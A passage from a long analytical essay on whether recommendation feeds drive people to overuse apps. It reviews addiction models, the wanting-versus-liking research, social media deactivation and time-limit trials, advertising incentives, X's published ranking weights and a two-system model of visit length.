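where C is the time spent on the video, on a logarithmic scale, and T is a fading total of earlier watching. A larger b means that the viewer tires sooner. If w is positive, earlier watching makes further watching more attractive. With a = 2, b = 1 and no history, for example, value peaks at C = 2. With w = 0.5 and T = 1, it peaks at 2.5.

Xu's team found a positive w in records from 10,000 volunteers on one short-video platform and from 1,411 users of the video app Kuaishou. The value of watching peaked after an average of 6.7 minutes for the volunteers and 4.9 minutes for the Kuaishou users, then fell as viewers tired. Records from the shopping site Taobao showed almost no such pattern.

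These figures are much weaker evidence of addiction than they seem. The value of the videos to viewers is estimated from predicted clicks and the share of each video watched, rather than from viewers' own reports, so watch time enters both sides of the equation. The stock resets to zero after an hour's break, whereas the economic theory is about use that builds up over much longer periods. The peak comes from the ratio a/b, which is where value would peak even if w were zero, so somebody who watched cooking clips for seven minutes and then got bored would fit the curve quite well.

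The researchers then built AddictSim, a language model trained to imitate viewers and predict how long they will watch. They used the addiction equation as its training reward, then tested feeds that mixed in more categories and less popular videos. In the simulation, the peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3 and w became negative. That could mean variety breaks a compulsive pattern, or just that people find less popular videos less interesting.

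Xu and colleagues suggest using more varied feeds to protect teenagers, but they also write that "the same underlying addictive mechanisms can be leveraged to optimize platform growth". For adults, they propose using the simulator to predict when viewers will tire and scheduling videos to keep them coming back without burning out. They say similar videos are a main cause of fatigue, although they had earlier concluded from the simulation that similar videos keep people watching for longer. If similar videos do cause fatigue, a platform could keep adults watching by using the same variety recommended to protect teenagers.

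## Whether people value what they keep using

A record of what someone watched can't show whether they valued it, because people and animals sometimes work hard for things they don't enjoy. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson explain this by separating wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure it gives. They developed the idea to explain drug addiction, but it also suggests how a feed could hold viewers without pleasing them.

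### Wanting and liking

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence, much of it from rats. A rat licks its lips at a sweet taste and gapes at a bitter one, much as a human baby does, so researchers can judge from its face how much it likes a food. Rats with almost no dopamine still liked sugar by this test but no longer wanted it. When researchers stimulated rats' dopamine systems, the animals pursued food harder but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

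Rats can even want something painful. In one experiment, researchers stimulated the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion and motivation, when rats encountered a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept going back to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

Wanting in this sense is a pull triggered by a cue, such as the sight of a cigarette packet, and it can differ from what a person has decided to do. It can also be unconscious. In another study, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

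Some of the best human evidence outside drug use comes from Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. Patients may have little interest in treats but still rate chocolate and milkshakes normally when they taste them. Some medicines for the disease act directly on dopamine receptors. Up to 45 per cent of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Robinson and Berridge also cite brain scans in which some compulsive gamblers and binge eaters respond unusually strongly to cues for gambling or food.

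This is good evidence that wanting and liking can separate in humans, but it comes from patients and people with severe problems. Someone who scrolls for an hour after dinner may be in a quite different state. Researchers rarely measure the two separately in ordinary media users, although one trial did so over four weeks with people who talked to chatbots.

The research on wanting helps address a weakness in the comparison between feeds and slot machines. Anyone who chose by expected reward would prefer a reliable feed to an unpredictable one. But rats are more attracted to a cue that predicts food half the time than to one that predicts it every time. If people respond to videos in the same way, an unpredictable feed could attract them more strongly while giving them fewer videos they like.

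### Paying people to use their phones less

Economists say a person has a self-control problem if they use more of something today than they would have chosen for themselves in advance.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) looked for such problems in about 2,000 American adults recruited in 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. An app on each person's phone recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these combined.

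The economists offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from this use over three weeks. The group cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent, so they must have valued much of that time at less than $2.50 an hour. They used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and for 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The reduction continued after the payments ended, which suggests that habit accounts for part of the use.

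Another random draw decided who could set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect only the next day. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78 per cent still had limits tight enough to restrict their use in the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks, though about half of that time moved to other apps. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which people content with their use would have little reason to do.

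The experiment's best-known figure, that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use, comes from a model. The limits alone reduced use by 22 minutes a day. In the model, each day's use also increases demand on later days, so permanently removing the self-control problem would gradually lower use by 48 minutes a day. The exact figure depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds to price. Participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective.

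Allcott, Gentzkow and Song repeated the estimate in a 2026 policy brief, giving it as about one-third, but the data are still from 2020 and don't cover TikTok. Even if the estimate is right, people would still choose more than two-thirds of their use in advance.

### Leaving a platform

Another way to measure value is to take a service away and ask people how they feel. In 2018, Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the American midterm elections. Those who deactivated reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). They also used Facebook less once they were free to return.

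*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, which academics and Meta researchers ran before the 2020 US presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered about a quarter of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one week, so the trial measured the effect of five extra weeks away. Participants then said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

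Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Either change would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the many other outcomes they tested. The Facebook effect was about a fifth as large as the average effect of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness.

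Participants mostly swapped one app for another. Those who left Facebook spent 37 minutes a day less on it but only 9 minutes less on their phones, and those who left Instagram did not clearly reduce their phone use. The trial therefore compares Facebook and Instagram with whatever else people do on their phones, and is weak evidence about what would happen if they spent less time on their phones.

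In Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson objects that the survey questions were not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety, and that the weeks before a presidential election are a poor guide to ordinary use. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited completed the trial. These are good reasons not to generalise far from the trial, although its effects were not clearly different for people more engaged in politics. Rathje, Asimovic and colleagues plan a similar experiment in 23 countries, described in *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*.

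Cutting phone use may improve well-being more than deactivation does. In a 2025 trial, Noah Castelo and colleagues asked 467 adults to block the internet on their phones for two weeks while keeping calls and text messages. Participants' well-being and mental health improved considerably more than in the deactivation trials, and they did better on a test of sustained attention. Many didn't keep the block on for the full two weeks. Participants also knew what the block was supposed to do, so expectation may explain some of the improvement they reported.

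Expectation is an even bigger problem when people choose whether to take a break. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* followed 373 people aged 18 to 24 through two ordinary weeks, then offered them a week without Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and X. Symptoms of depression fell by about a quarter among those who accepted, but the study had no randomly assigned comparison group.

The results for short video are mixed. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes a four-week experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Participants who turned off personalised recommendations used the app less afterwards and said they worked or studied more efficiently. Those who stopped using Douyin altogether reported worse mental health, and their use afterwards was much the same as before. Perhaps they had lost something they enjoyed, or a way of coping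 with stress. Either way, the result is evidence against assuming that people would be better off without short videos. *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a talk at the SIPS psychology conference, described a trial in which TikTok users turned off personalisation for two weeks. The trial had 700 participants and was still running in June 2025.

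### Skipping to escape boredom

People may also misjudge what they will enjoy. In *Fast-Forward to Boredom* (2024), Tam and Inzlicht asked 231 people to imagine watching videos for ten minutes, with or without the option to skip. The participants expected to be less bored if they could skip, and 81 per cent preferred that option. Tam and Inzlicht then had other people try both conditions in random order and rate their boredom from 1 to 7.

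| What people did | Participants | Boredom without skipping | Boredom with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined watching videos | 231 | 4.59 | 3.56 |
| Watched one 10-minute video, or chose among seven 5-minute ones | 159 students | 3.26 | 3.72 |
| Watched a video straight through, or skipped around a 50-minute one | 166 students | 3.02 | 3.47 |
| Watched what they liked on YouTube | 174 students | 2.49 | 2.74 |
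| Read one article, or chose among seven short ones | 178 adults | 2.57 | 2.58 |
| Watched one 10-minute video, or chose among fourteen 5-minute ones | 175 adults | 2.38 | 2.40 |

In the first two viewing experiments with students, the option to skip increased boredom by about a quarter of a standard deviation and made viewing less satisfying. On YouTube, where people could choose their own videos, the effect on boredom was smaller and satisfaction was almost the same with and without skipping.

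Neither experiment with older and more varied adults found an overall difference in boredom. Participants were more bored during whichever activity came second, which may have hidden an effect of skipping. But when Tam and Inzlicht compared only the first activity in the final experiment, the difference was still too small to rule out chance.

The experiments are decent evidence that skipping relieves boredom less than students expect. They are weaker evidence about TikTok, because most of the videos were five-minute documentaries. Someone who leaves a documentary halfway through may lose track of the content, which doesn't happen with a twenty-second joke.

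### Regret after a session

A person's overall opinion of an app can hide large differences between one use and the next. Kai Lukoff and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?*, interviewed smartphone users, logged 86,402 sessions of app use and asked them about it as it happened. People found their use less meaningful when they picked up the phone out of habit to pass the time, or used it for entertainment or to browse social media without posting.

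In *Reflect, not Regret*, Cho and colleagues (2021) asked 29 Android users over a week whether they regretted what they had just done on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube or the Korean messaging app KakaoTalk. People regretted using some features more often than others in the same app. Short recommended videos, for example, tempted people to watch just a little more until they had watched for a long time.

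A sample of twenty-nine people is too small to show how common such regret is, but the method is well suited to studying the concern about engagement because it can distinguish a recommended video from a message on the same app. Its main difficulty is that regret also depends on what else a person could have been doing. A student may regret watching a cooking clip the night before an exam but enjoy the same clip on a train.

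### The price of giving up a service

The amount people want to be paid to give up a service seems to contradict the idea that they get little from it. In the 2018 Facebook trial, the median person asked for about $100 to stay away for four weeks, even though those who left felt slightly better afterwards. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a lower median in 2016, about $48 to give up Facebook for a month.

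These sums are less impressive per hour. The Allcott and colleagues trial recorded about 51 minutes a day on the Facebook app among people who had not deactivated it for the full six weeks. At that rate, $48 a month comes to just under $2 an hour, which suggests that people do not value every minute highly. The $48 also includes compensation for losing touch with friends who stay, and some people would rather that everyone left together. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has found that people demand far more to give up a platform than they would pay to keep it, and suggests that people may give both answers partly in protest at the question.

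Suppose a woman spends an hour a day on Instagram, ten minutes arranging to see friends and fifty watching short videos. She might want to be paid $50 to leave for a month because she would miss the invitations. If she left, her mood might barely change, because she would watch videos on another app. She might regret most of the fifty minutes when she puts the phone down. But on Sunday morning she might set herself a limit of half an hour, because she likes a few videos after work.

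All four answers could be honest. The payment is for the whole service, including the invitations, and her mood also depends on the rest of her life. Her regret is about one evening and may include some guilt about the washing-up. Her mood is more useful for judging harm, but the limit and the regret are better evidence of overconsumption than her mood or the price, because they concern the extra time rather than the whole app.

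### Average users, heavy users and adolescents

At the start of the *Digital Addiction* experiment, 42 per cent of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and almost all the rest said too much. Those who wanted to cut down wanted to do so by 34 per cent on average. Most people still thought their phones made their lives better, while 19 per cent thought they made them worse. The average participant wanted to spend 22 per cent less time on Facebook but slightly more on music and podcast apps. The average adult user therefore seems to moderately overconsume some kinds of content, with at most a small effect on mood.

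The evidence about heavy users is less clear. Payments and limits helped people more if they had reported more signs of addiction or more interest in cutting down. But in the 2020 trial, the effect of leaving Facebook or Instagram didn't clearly differ between people who used them more than the median and those who used them less. Hours of use may be a poor guide to who has a problem, and splitting people at the median groups the heaviest users with many moderate ones. A small average effect also doesn't rule out a badly affected minority, though it doesn't show that one exists. If leaving Facebook improved the mood of one person in twenty by one standard deviation and did nothing for anyone else, the average gain would be 0.05 standard deviations, close to what the researchers found.

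Most of the evidence on adolescents is correlational. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* compares this to the association between well-being and eating potatoes. It also reports a more recent study of teenagers that found no detectable effect. These findings give reason to doubt that technology explains much of the difference in well-being between teenagers. But an average across all kinds of use could miss harm from one kind, and comparing individuals could miss a change that affected a whole school.

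The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that social media is harming young people on a large scale. His side of the debate treats this as a question of product safety. A chapter in the World Happiness Report (2026) cites a survey in which a quarter of American 13- and 14-year-olds used social media for at least seven hours a day. Platformer rightly points out that a product can be unsafe for some children even if it has no measurable effect on the average teenager.

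A widely discussed 2025 review of 71 studies linked short video to poorer concentration, but that finding relied on only 14 studies, all from China (Reason, 2025). The link may also exist partly because people who already struggle to concentrate watch more short videos.

The largest trials excluded anyone under 18. The closest group to adolescents was women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram. Their emotional state improved by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice as much as in any other group by age and sex. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and a young woman who agrees to leave Instagram for $25 a week may be very different from a thirteen-year-old who spends seven hours a day on social media.

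## Why companies maximise attention

Companies compete for people's time because it is scarce and advertisers will pay for it, whether or not people value how they spend it. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described this scarcity in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), observing that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

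Simon was thinking about organisations whose managers had too much to read. He argued that a new information system helps only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A recommender does this when it sorts through millions of videos to show somebody ten. But Simon wanted the system to save people's attention, whereas a company that sells advertising earns more when its recommender takes up more of it.

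### How minutes become money

Advertisers often pay a set price for every thousand times people see an ad. Daily revenue is then

R = N × m × a × p/1000

where N is the number of users, m is the minutes each spends on the app, a is the number of ads per minute and p is the price per thousand views.

Suppose a video app has 100 million daily users, shows one ad a minute and charges advertisers $5 per thousand views. A change that keeps each user watching for four more minutes a day brings in another 2 cents per user per day, or $730 million a year across all users. The numbers are invented, but they show why a company might assign a large team to a change that most users would barely notice.

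Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported that an average of 3.64 billion people a day used at least one of its apps in September 2026. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion between July and September, according to ABP Live's *Meta Q3 Earnings* (2026), which was about 98 per cent of Meta's revenue. Meta therefore made roughly $17 from advertising per daily user over the quarter, or 19 cents a day. It showed 10 per cent more ads than a year earlier and charged 14 per cent more for each. Its daily users grew by only 3 per cent, so the average user saw about 7 per cent more ads.

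In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said that revenue depends mainly on how engaging the apps are and how well Meta makes money from that engagement. Time spent on Instagram had grown by at least 10 per cent in a year, largely because of better recommendations. She also called time spent a strong indicator that Meta is matching people with better content. This may often be true, but critics dispute it.

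An extra minute probably earns less than the average minute, because advertisers won't buy unlimited views at the same price. A company can also fit more ads into each minute, but some users will then watch less. Suppose people would watch for M minutes without ads, and each additional ad per minute drives away k minutes of viewing. The number of ads each person sees is

a(M − ka)

which is highest when a = M/2k. If M is 60 and k is 30, the company does best with one ad a minute, and each person watches for 30 minutes and sees 30 ads. If more compelling content raises M to 80, the best choice is 1.33 ads a minute, and each person watches for 40 minutes and sees about 53 ads. Raising the app's appeal by a third has raised ad views by 78 per cent, partly because the company can now show more ads without losing as many viewers. Real viewers won't follow a straight line, but the example shows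 how a company can take back some of an improvement by adding advertising.

### Subscriptions

A subscription service gets the same fee from someone who watches ten hours a month as from someone who watches a hundred. It mainly needs people to stay. If 3 per cent of subscribers leave each month, the average subscriber stays for about 33 months and pays $500 in total at $15 a month. If only 2 per cent leave, the average stay is 50 months and the total is $750. An extra hour of viewing each night raises that total only if it makes people less likely to cancel.

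Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) gives some support to the contrast. Members watched more than 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, only 2 per cent more than a year earlier, while second-quarter revenue grew by 13 per cent. Live programmes account for only about 1 per cent of viewing hours, but live events produced six of Netflix's ten best days for new sign-ups in the past five years. Netflix now tells shareholders that "not all hours are equal" and plans to publish its viewing figures once a year instead of twice. It has an obvious reason to play down viewing hours when they are growing slowly, but the sign-up figures suggest that some hours do matter more to its business than others.

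Viewing hours still matter to Netflix. Its co-chief executive Greg Peters told analysts that they are a key factor in the value it delivers, which helps it keep members, StreamTV Insider reported. Netflix also expects about $3 billion of its roughly $51 billion in 2026 revenue to come from advertising, about double the previous year's advertising revenue. Members who love a title come back more often, according to Netflix's *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026). But a member who opens the app every evening out of habit is also unlikely to cancel. Subscriptions therefore weaken the incentive to lengthen each session more than they weaken the incentive to form a habit.

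### What critics object to

The legal scholar Tim Wu traces the business of reselling attention to 1833, when Benjamin Day launched the New York *Sun* at a penny a copy and relied on advertisers for his profit. In *The Attention Merchants* (2016), Wu argues that competition for attention tends to favour whatever is most lurid, and that advertisers keep moving into parts of life that used to be free of advertising. He has also argued that competition authorities should treat attention as a price that people pay.

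To show that people give up too much attention, Wu would need evidence that they give up more than they would agree to if they knew the terms in advance, or that companies facing weak competition add advertising much as a monopolist raises prices. The rise in ads per person at Meta isn't enough to show this, because people have also been spending more time on its apps and may not be seeing more ads per minute.

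James Williams, who worked on advertising at Google before becoming a philosopher, is more concerned with what people fail to do while they are looking at a screen. In *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018), he compares persuasive technology to a satnav that takes drivers somewhere they didn't ask to go. Such technology might keep someone from reading the book she meant to read tonight or, over several years, from living the life she wants. At worst, he argues, it weakens her ability to work out what she wants.

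The claim about tonight's book is easier to test, and the *Digital Addiction* experiment supports it, since people used their apps less when they could set limits in advance. There is no comparable evidence that feeds damage people's ability to choose their goals. To test that, researchers would probably need to randomly assign some people to use a feed less and track how everyone's goals changed over several years.

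In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argues that companies record far more behaviour than they need to run their services, use the records to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to other businesses. In her account, this gives companies a reason to steer people towards profitable actions, because the surest way to predict behaviour is to influence it.

Companies profit from prediction. Meta told investors that improved models of its users and ads had raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3 per cent and conversions, such as purchases, by 15.7 per cent. Steering is harder to demonstrate, because a well-aimed ad may reach somebody who was going to buy the product anyway. When eBay stopped paying for ads on searches for its own name in an experiment, almost all the visitors those ads would have brought came through ordinary search results instead. To show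 that companies steer people, researchers would have to withhold targeted ads from a random group and find that its members behaved differently from people who saw the ads. Even if Zuboff is right, her objection would apply equally to an app that people used for five minutes a day, so it doesn't establish that people spend too much time on apps.

### Why competition may not help

Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, blame weak competition for much of the problem. People stay on a platform because their friends are there, so the company can neglect their experience. Since it doesn't charge users, it designs the feed around what advertisers will pay for. Cooper and Arnao think users would get better feeds if platforms faced more rivals, but they don't measure how much better.

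TikTok complicates this argument. It was a large new competitor that succeeded with a feed that was very good at holding attention, which YouTube and Instagram then imitated. Cooper and Arnao respond that these companies all depend on advertising and so have the same incentives. That seems right, but it suggests that adding more companies of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. If people choose an app on impulse when they are tired, the one with the strongest pull will tend to win. Competition should work better for choices people make deliberately, such as which service to pay for over the coming year.

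Competition can also fail because people's choices depend on one another. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes a "product market trap", in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer it not to exist. To test the idea, the economists asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to go without TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They told students that they would later draw an offer at random and make it only to those whose answers implied they would accept, so a student who exaggerated the payment she needed could miss an offer she would have liked.

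| Four weeks without the app | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Wants to be paid $55 | Wants to be paid $47 |
| Leaving when the researchers also ask other participants on campus to leave | Wants to be paid $39 | Wants to be paid $37 |
| All participants on campus leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user would pay $24 for all the study's participants, herself included, to stop using it for a month, but would have to be paid $55 to stop alone, so she keeps using it. A lack of self-control can't explain this by itself, because a student who only wanted help to stop should have been willing to leave alone for very little. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok said they stayed mainly because they feared missing out.

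Students who didn't use the apps were even keener to have them switched off. Ordinary estimates of a product's value miss this effect because they assume that people who don't use the product are unaffected. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) found that the apps benefited students by the standard measure but made them worse off once the estimate included the harm of being left out.

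These results need to be read with care because the students were valuing a month's break among participants at their university, which is different from a world without TikTok. Somebody might enjoy a shared break but still want the app back afterwards. In the experiment, 60 per cent of TikTok users valued the app negatively, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, 46 per cent valued the app negatively and 57 per cent said they would prefer a world without it, so which app appears to be the worse trap depends on the method.

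A student might also doubt that researchers could get everyone else to leave, and if she thought the offer would never be carried out, she could use her answer to express disapproval. College students probably fear missing out more than older adults, who may use the apps for other reasons. Some of the economists founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

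None of this easily explains why people want so much money to leave a platform on their own but would pay for everyone to leave together. The TikTok result is fairly good evidence that students are trapped, but the $6 result for Instagram is much less convincing because it is so close to zero. Breaking up a large platform might not free students, because they could fear missing out on each of the smaller ones. A platform can even gain users by making life worse for people who don't use it. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments, and X hides full threads, from people without accounts.

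A private stream of generated music is unlikely to create this kind of trap, because a student who doesn't listen to her friend's personal songs isn't missing a shared conversation. If such a service kept people listening against their better judgment, the reason would have to be something else, such as habit or the appeal of the music.

### Replies to the critics

The simplest defence is that people choose these services and can stop whenever they like. This is a good answer to the claim that social media is worthless, since about 90 per cent of the students who used TikTok or Instagram valued having access. But it does little to answer the claim that people overuse it, because that dispute is about whether what they do in the moment reflects what they want on reflection. Because of the trap, a student's choice to use TikTok also can't show that she and her friends are all better off for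 having it, since she may be right to use it only while they do.

Economists have also tried to measure the benefits of free services. In surveys published in 2019, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median American would want about $17,500 a year to give up search engines, $8,400 to give up email and $320 to give up social media. By this measure, free services provide a very large consumer surplus, which is the value people get beyond what they pay. Advertising also lets people who couldn't afford a subscription use the same service as everyone else. To replace its recent advertising revenue, Meta would have to collect an average of about $70 a year from every daily user, and many of those users live in poor countries.

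These figures are a strong argument against abolishing free services, but they give little support for designing them to maximise the time people spend on them. People usually want to finish quickly with search, the most valuable service on the list. Like the payments people want for giving up Facebook, the survey answers also measure the value of the whole service rather than the value of the last half hour spent on it in an evening.

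One reply is that people made similar complaints about earlier media. Eighteenth-century critics worried that novels were addictive, and in 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she studied were addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes how each new technology sets off similar fears. In her account, politicians ask scientists for answers, researchers start almost from scratch, and by the time they have good evidence, the public is worrying about a newer technology.

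This history is a good reason not to treat alarm as evidence of harm. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, for example, used the gradual spread of television across the United States to study children who had it before they started school, and found no sign that it lowered their later test scores. But exaggerated fears can still have some basis. In Italy, Ruben Durante and colleagues found that people who had early access to Silvio Berlusconi's entertainment channels were later more likely to vote for him, and that those who had watched them as children did worse on cognitive tests as adults. Feeds also change according to where previous users stopped, which novels don't, so a false alarm about novels doesn't settle the question for feeds. Orben's complaint is mainly that research arrives too late, which is a reason to do it sooner.

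Finally, critics of regulation say that it is paternalistic to override what people choose to watch. An outsider who calls someone's favourite videos worthless may indeed have different tastes. The objection is also reasonable when applied to switching off a platform for everyone, since 40 per cent of the TikTok users in the student experiment did not value it negatively. But it doesn't apply to limits people set for themselves, or to a company that asks users what they want and designs the feed accordingly. Critics also have a weaker case when they treat the current feed as simply what people chose, because the company decides what plays next and whether it starts automatically.

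## How feeds select for engagement

Advertising revenue and subscription renewals arrive too late for a recommender to use them to choose the next video. Companies use engagement because they can record it for every item: each person watches, taps or moves on. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes predicting engagement as the core logic of social media feeds, even where it makes up only a small part of the code.

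X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its For You feed, so outsiders can follow a post through each step. The company released a first version on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land, and added its actual ranking weights on 13 August.

### From post to feed

The first step is retrieval, which narrows millions of posts to a manageable number.

X's documentation for the May version (X, 2026) describes two sources of posts: accounts the user follows and everyone else. To search posts from everyone else, a neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers and each post into another list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts by blocked authors and anything the user has already seen.

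A second model estimates how likely this user is to take each of many actions, such as liking the post, replying, following the author or reporting it. The software combines these estimates into a score:

score = Σ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of action k, and wₖ is the weight X gives that action. Harmful or unwelcome actions have negative weights.

Re-ranking then adjusts the order. In the August version, a post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75 per cent of its score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent and a third about 44 per cent, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The software also separates posts that are too similar.

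Finally, the system logs what it showed and what the user did, and developers use these records to retrain the prediction model. If people reply to angry posts, the next version will predict more replies to similar posts. The records mostly cover posts that the system selected, so they contain little information about how people would have responded to the others.

### What the weights reward

The August weights favour actions that take some effort. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a link to share elsewhere. Pressing "not interested" has a weight of −43.2, and reporting a post −234.

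The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, so one report does not cancel out 468 likes, as some people concluded. X says a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a typical post has a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 0.002 per cent chance of a report, likes add 0.01 to its score and reports subtract less than 0.005.

Companies change these weights often. In Twitter's 2023 release, a like was worth 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported a different value for a reply, equal to 27 reposts, probably because Twitter revised the file soon after publishing it. X still keeps parts of its algorithm private, including the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according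 to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

What outsiders know about other platforms is older and comes mainly from leaks. Facebook began ranking for "meaningful social interactions" in 2018. Documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2021 gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and up to thirty for a substantial comment. In December 2021, the New York Times published a simplified formula from an internal TikTok document:

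score = P(like)·V(like) + P(comment)·V(comment) + E(playtime)·V(playtime) + P(play)·V(play)

P is a probability, E is an expected amount and V is the value TikTok assigns to each signal.

A company can change a weight without losing engagement. Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero in September 2020, and its data scientists found that people saw less misinformation and disturbing content but were just as active, the Washington Post reported.

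### Two videos

Suppose X has one place left in a user's feed and two videos to choose from. One shows a man restoring an old chair, and viewers would rate it 4.3 stars out of five on average. The other shows strangers arguing over a parking space, and viewers would rate it 2.9. The table uses X's August weights for four actions, with invented probabilities.

| Action | Weight | Chair: probability | Chair: points | Argument: probability | Argument: points |
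|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 6% | 0.030 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.100 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.3% | 0.060 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| Total | | | 0.068 | | 0.089 |

The argument scores about 30 per cent higher than the chair because of its replies, even though viewers are half as likely to like it and four times as likely to press "not interested". If X gave a reply a weight below about 3.7, the chair would score higher.

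Even if every prediction in this example were exactly right, the model would still choose the argument, because the formula doesn't include the star ratings viewers would give. With other weights or other videos, the score and the ratings could easily agree, and they probably do for much of what people watch.

### Why longer visits are ambiguous

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan base their argument about well-meaning platforms on a model in which a person has an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2. If the current item appeals to system 1, the person continues to the next one without deciding whether to stay on the platform. Otherwise, system 2 decides.

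The model has four parameters:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the person could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item triggers system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

A visit has two phases. In the first, system 2 wants to be there, which lasts for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. In the second, system 2 has had enough, but system 1 keeps the person going for an average of p/(1 − p) further items that are worth nothing to system 2. The expected length of a visit and its net benefit are therefore

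length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v̄ is 2 and W is 1. A company tries two changes to its feed, one that holds system 2's interest for longer and one that makes the videos more moreish.

| Feed | q | p | Videos per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

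Both changes lengthen the average visit from six videos to nine. A company that measured only visit length would consider them equally successful, although one nearly doubles the benefit and the other cuts it by three-quarters.

If the company keeps making the feed more moreish, visits lengthen until p reaches 5/6, when people watch ten videos and get no net benefit. Beyond that point, people using system 2 expect a visit to leave them worse off, so they stop visiting, and engagement collapses after its steady rise.

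Moreish videos can also be better. If v̄ is 1.6 + 0.8p and q is still 0.8, the benefit rises from 3 at p = 0 to 4 at p = 0.5, where people watch six videos. It then falls, reaching zero at p = 0.87, where they watch about 11.5. Engagement and benefit rise together at first and then diverge, as in Lehman's simulation.

The model assumes that system 2 correctly predicts how each visit will go, so nobody in the model regularly uses an app that leaves them worse off. This could understate the harm apps do, because people who open an app out of habit may make no such prediction and could keep returning after the benefit has turned negative. The model could also overstate the harm, because it gives no value to videos watched after system 2 has had enough, and these may still be worth something.

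### Clicks and strong preferences

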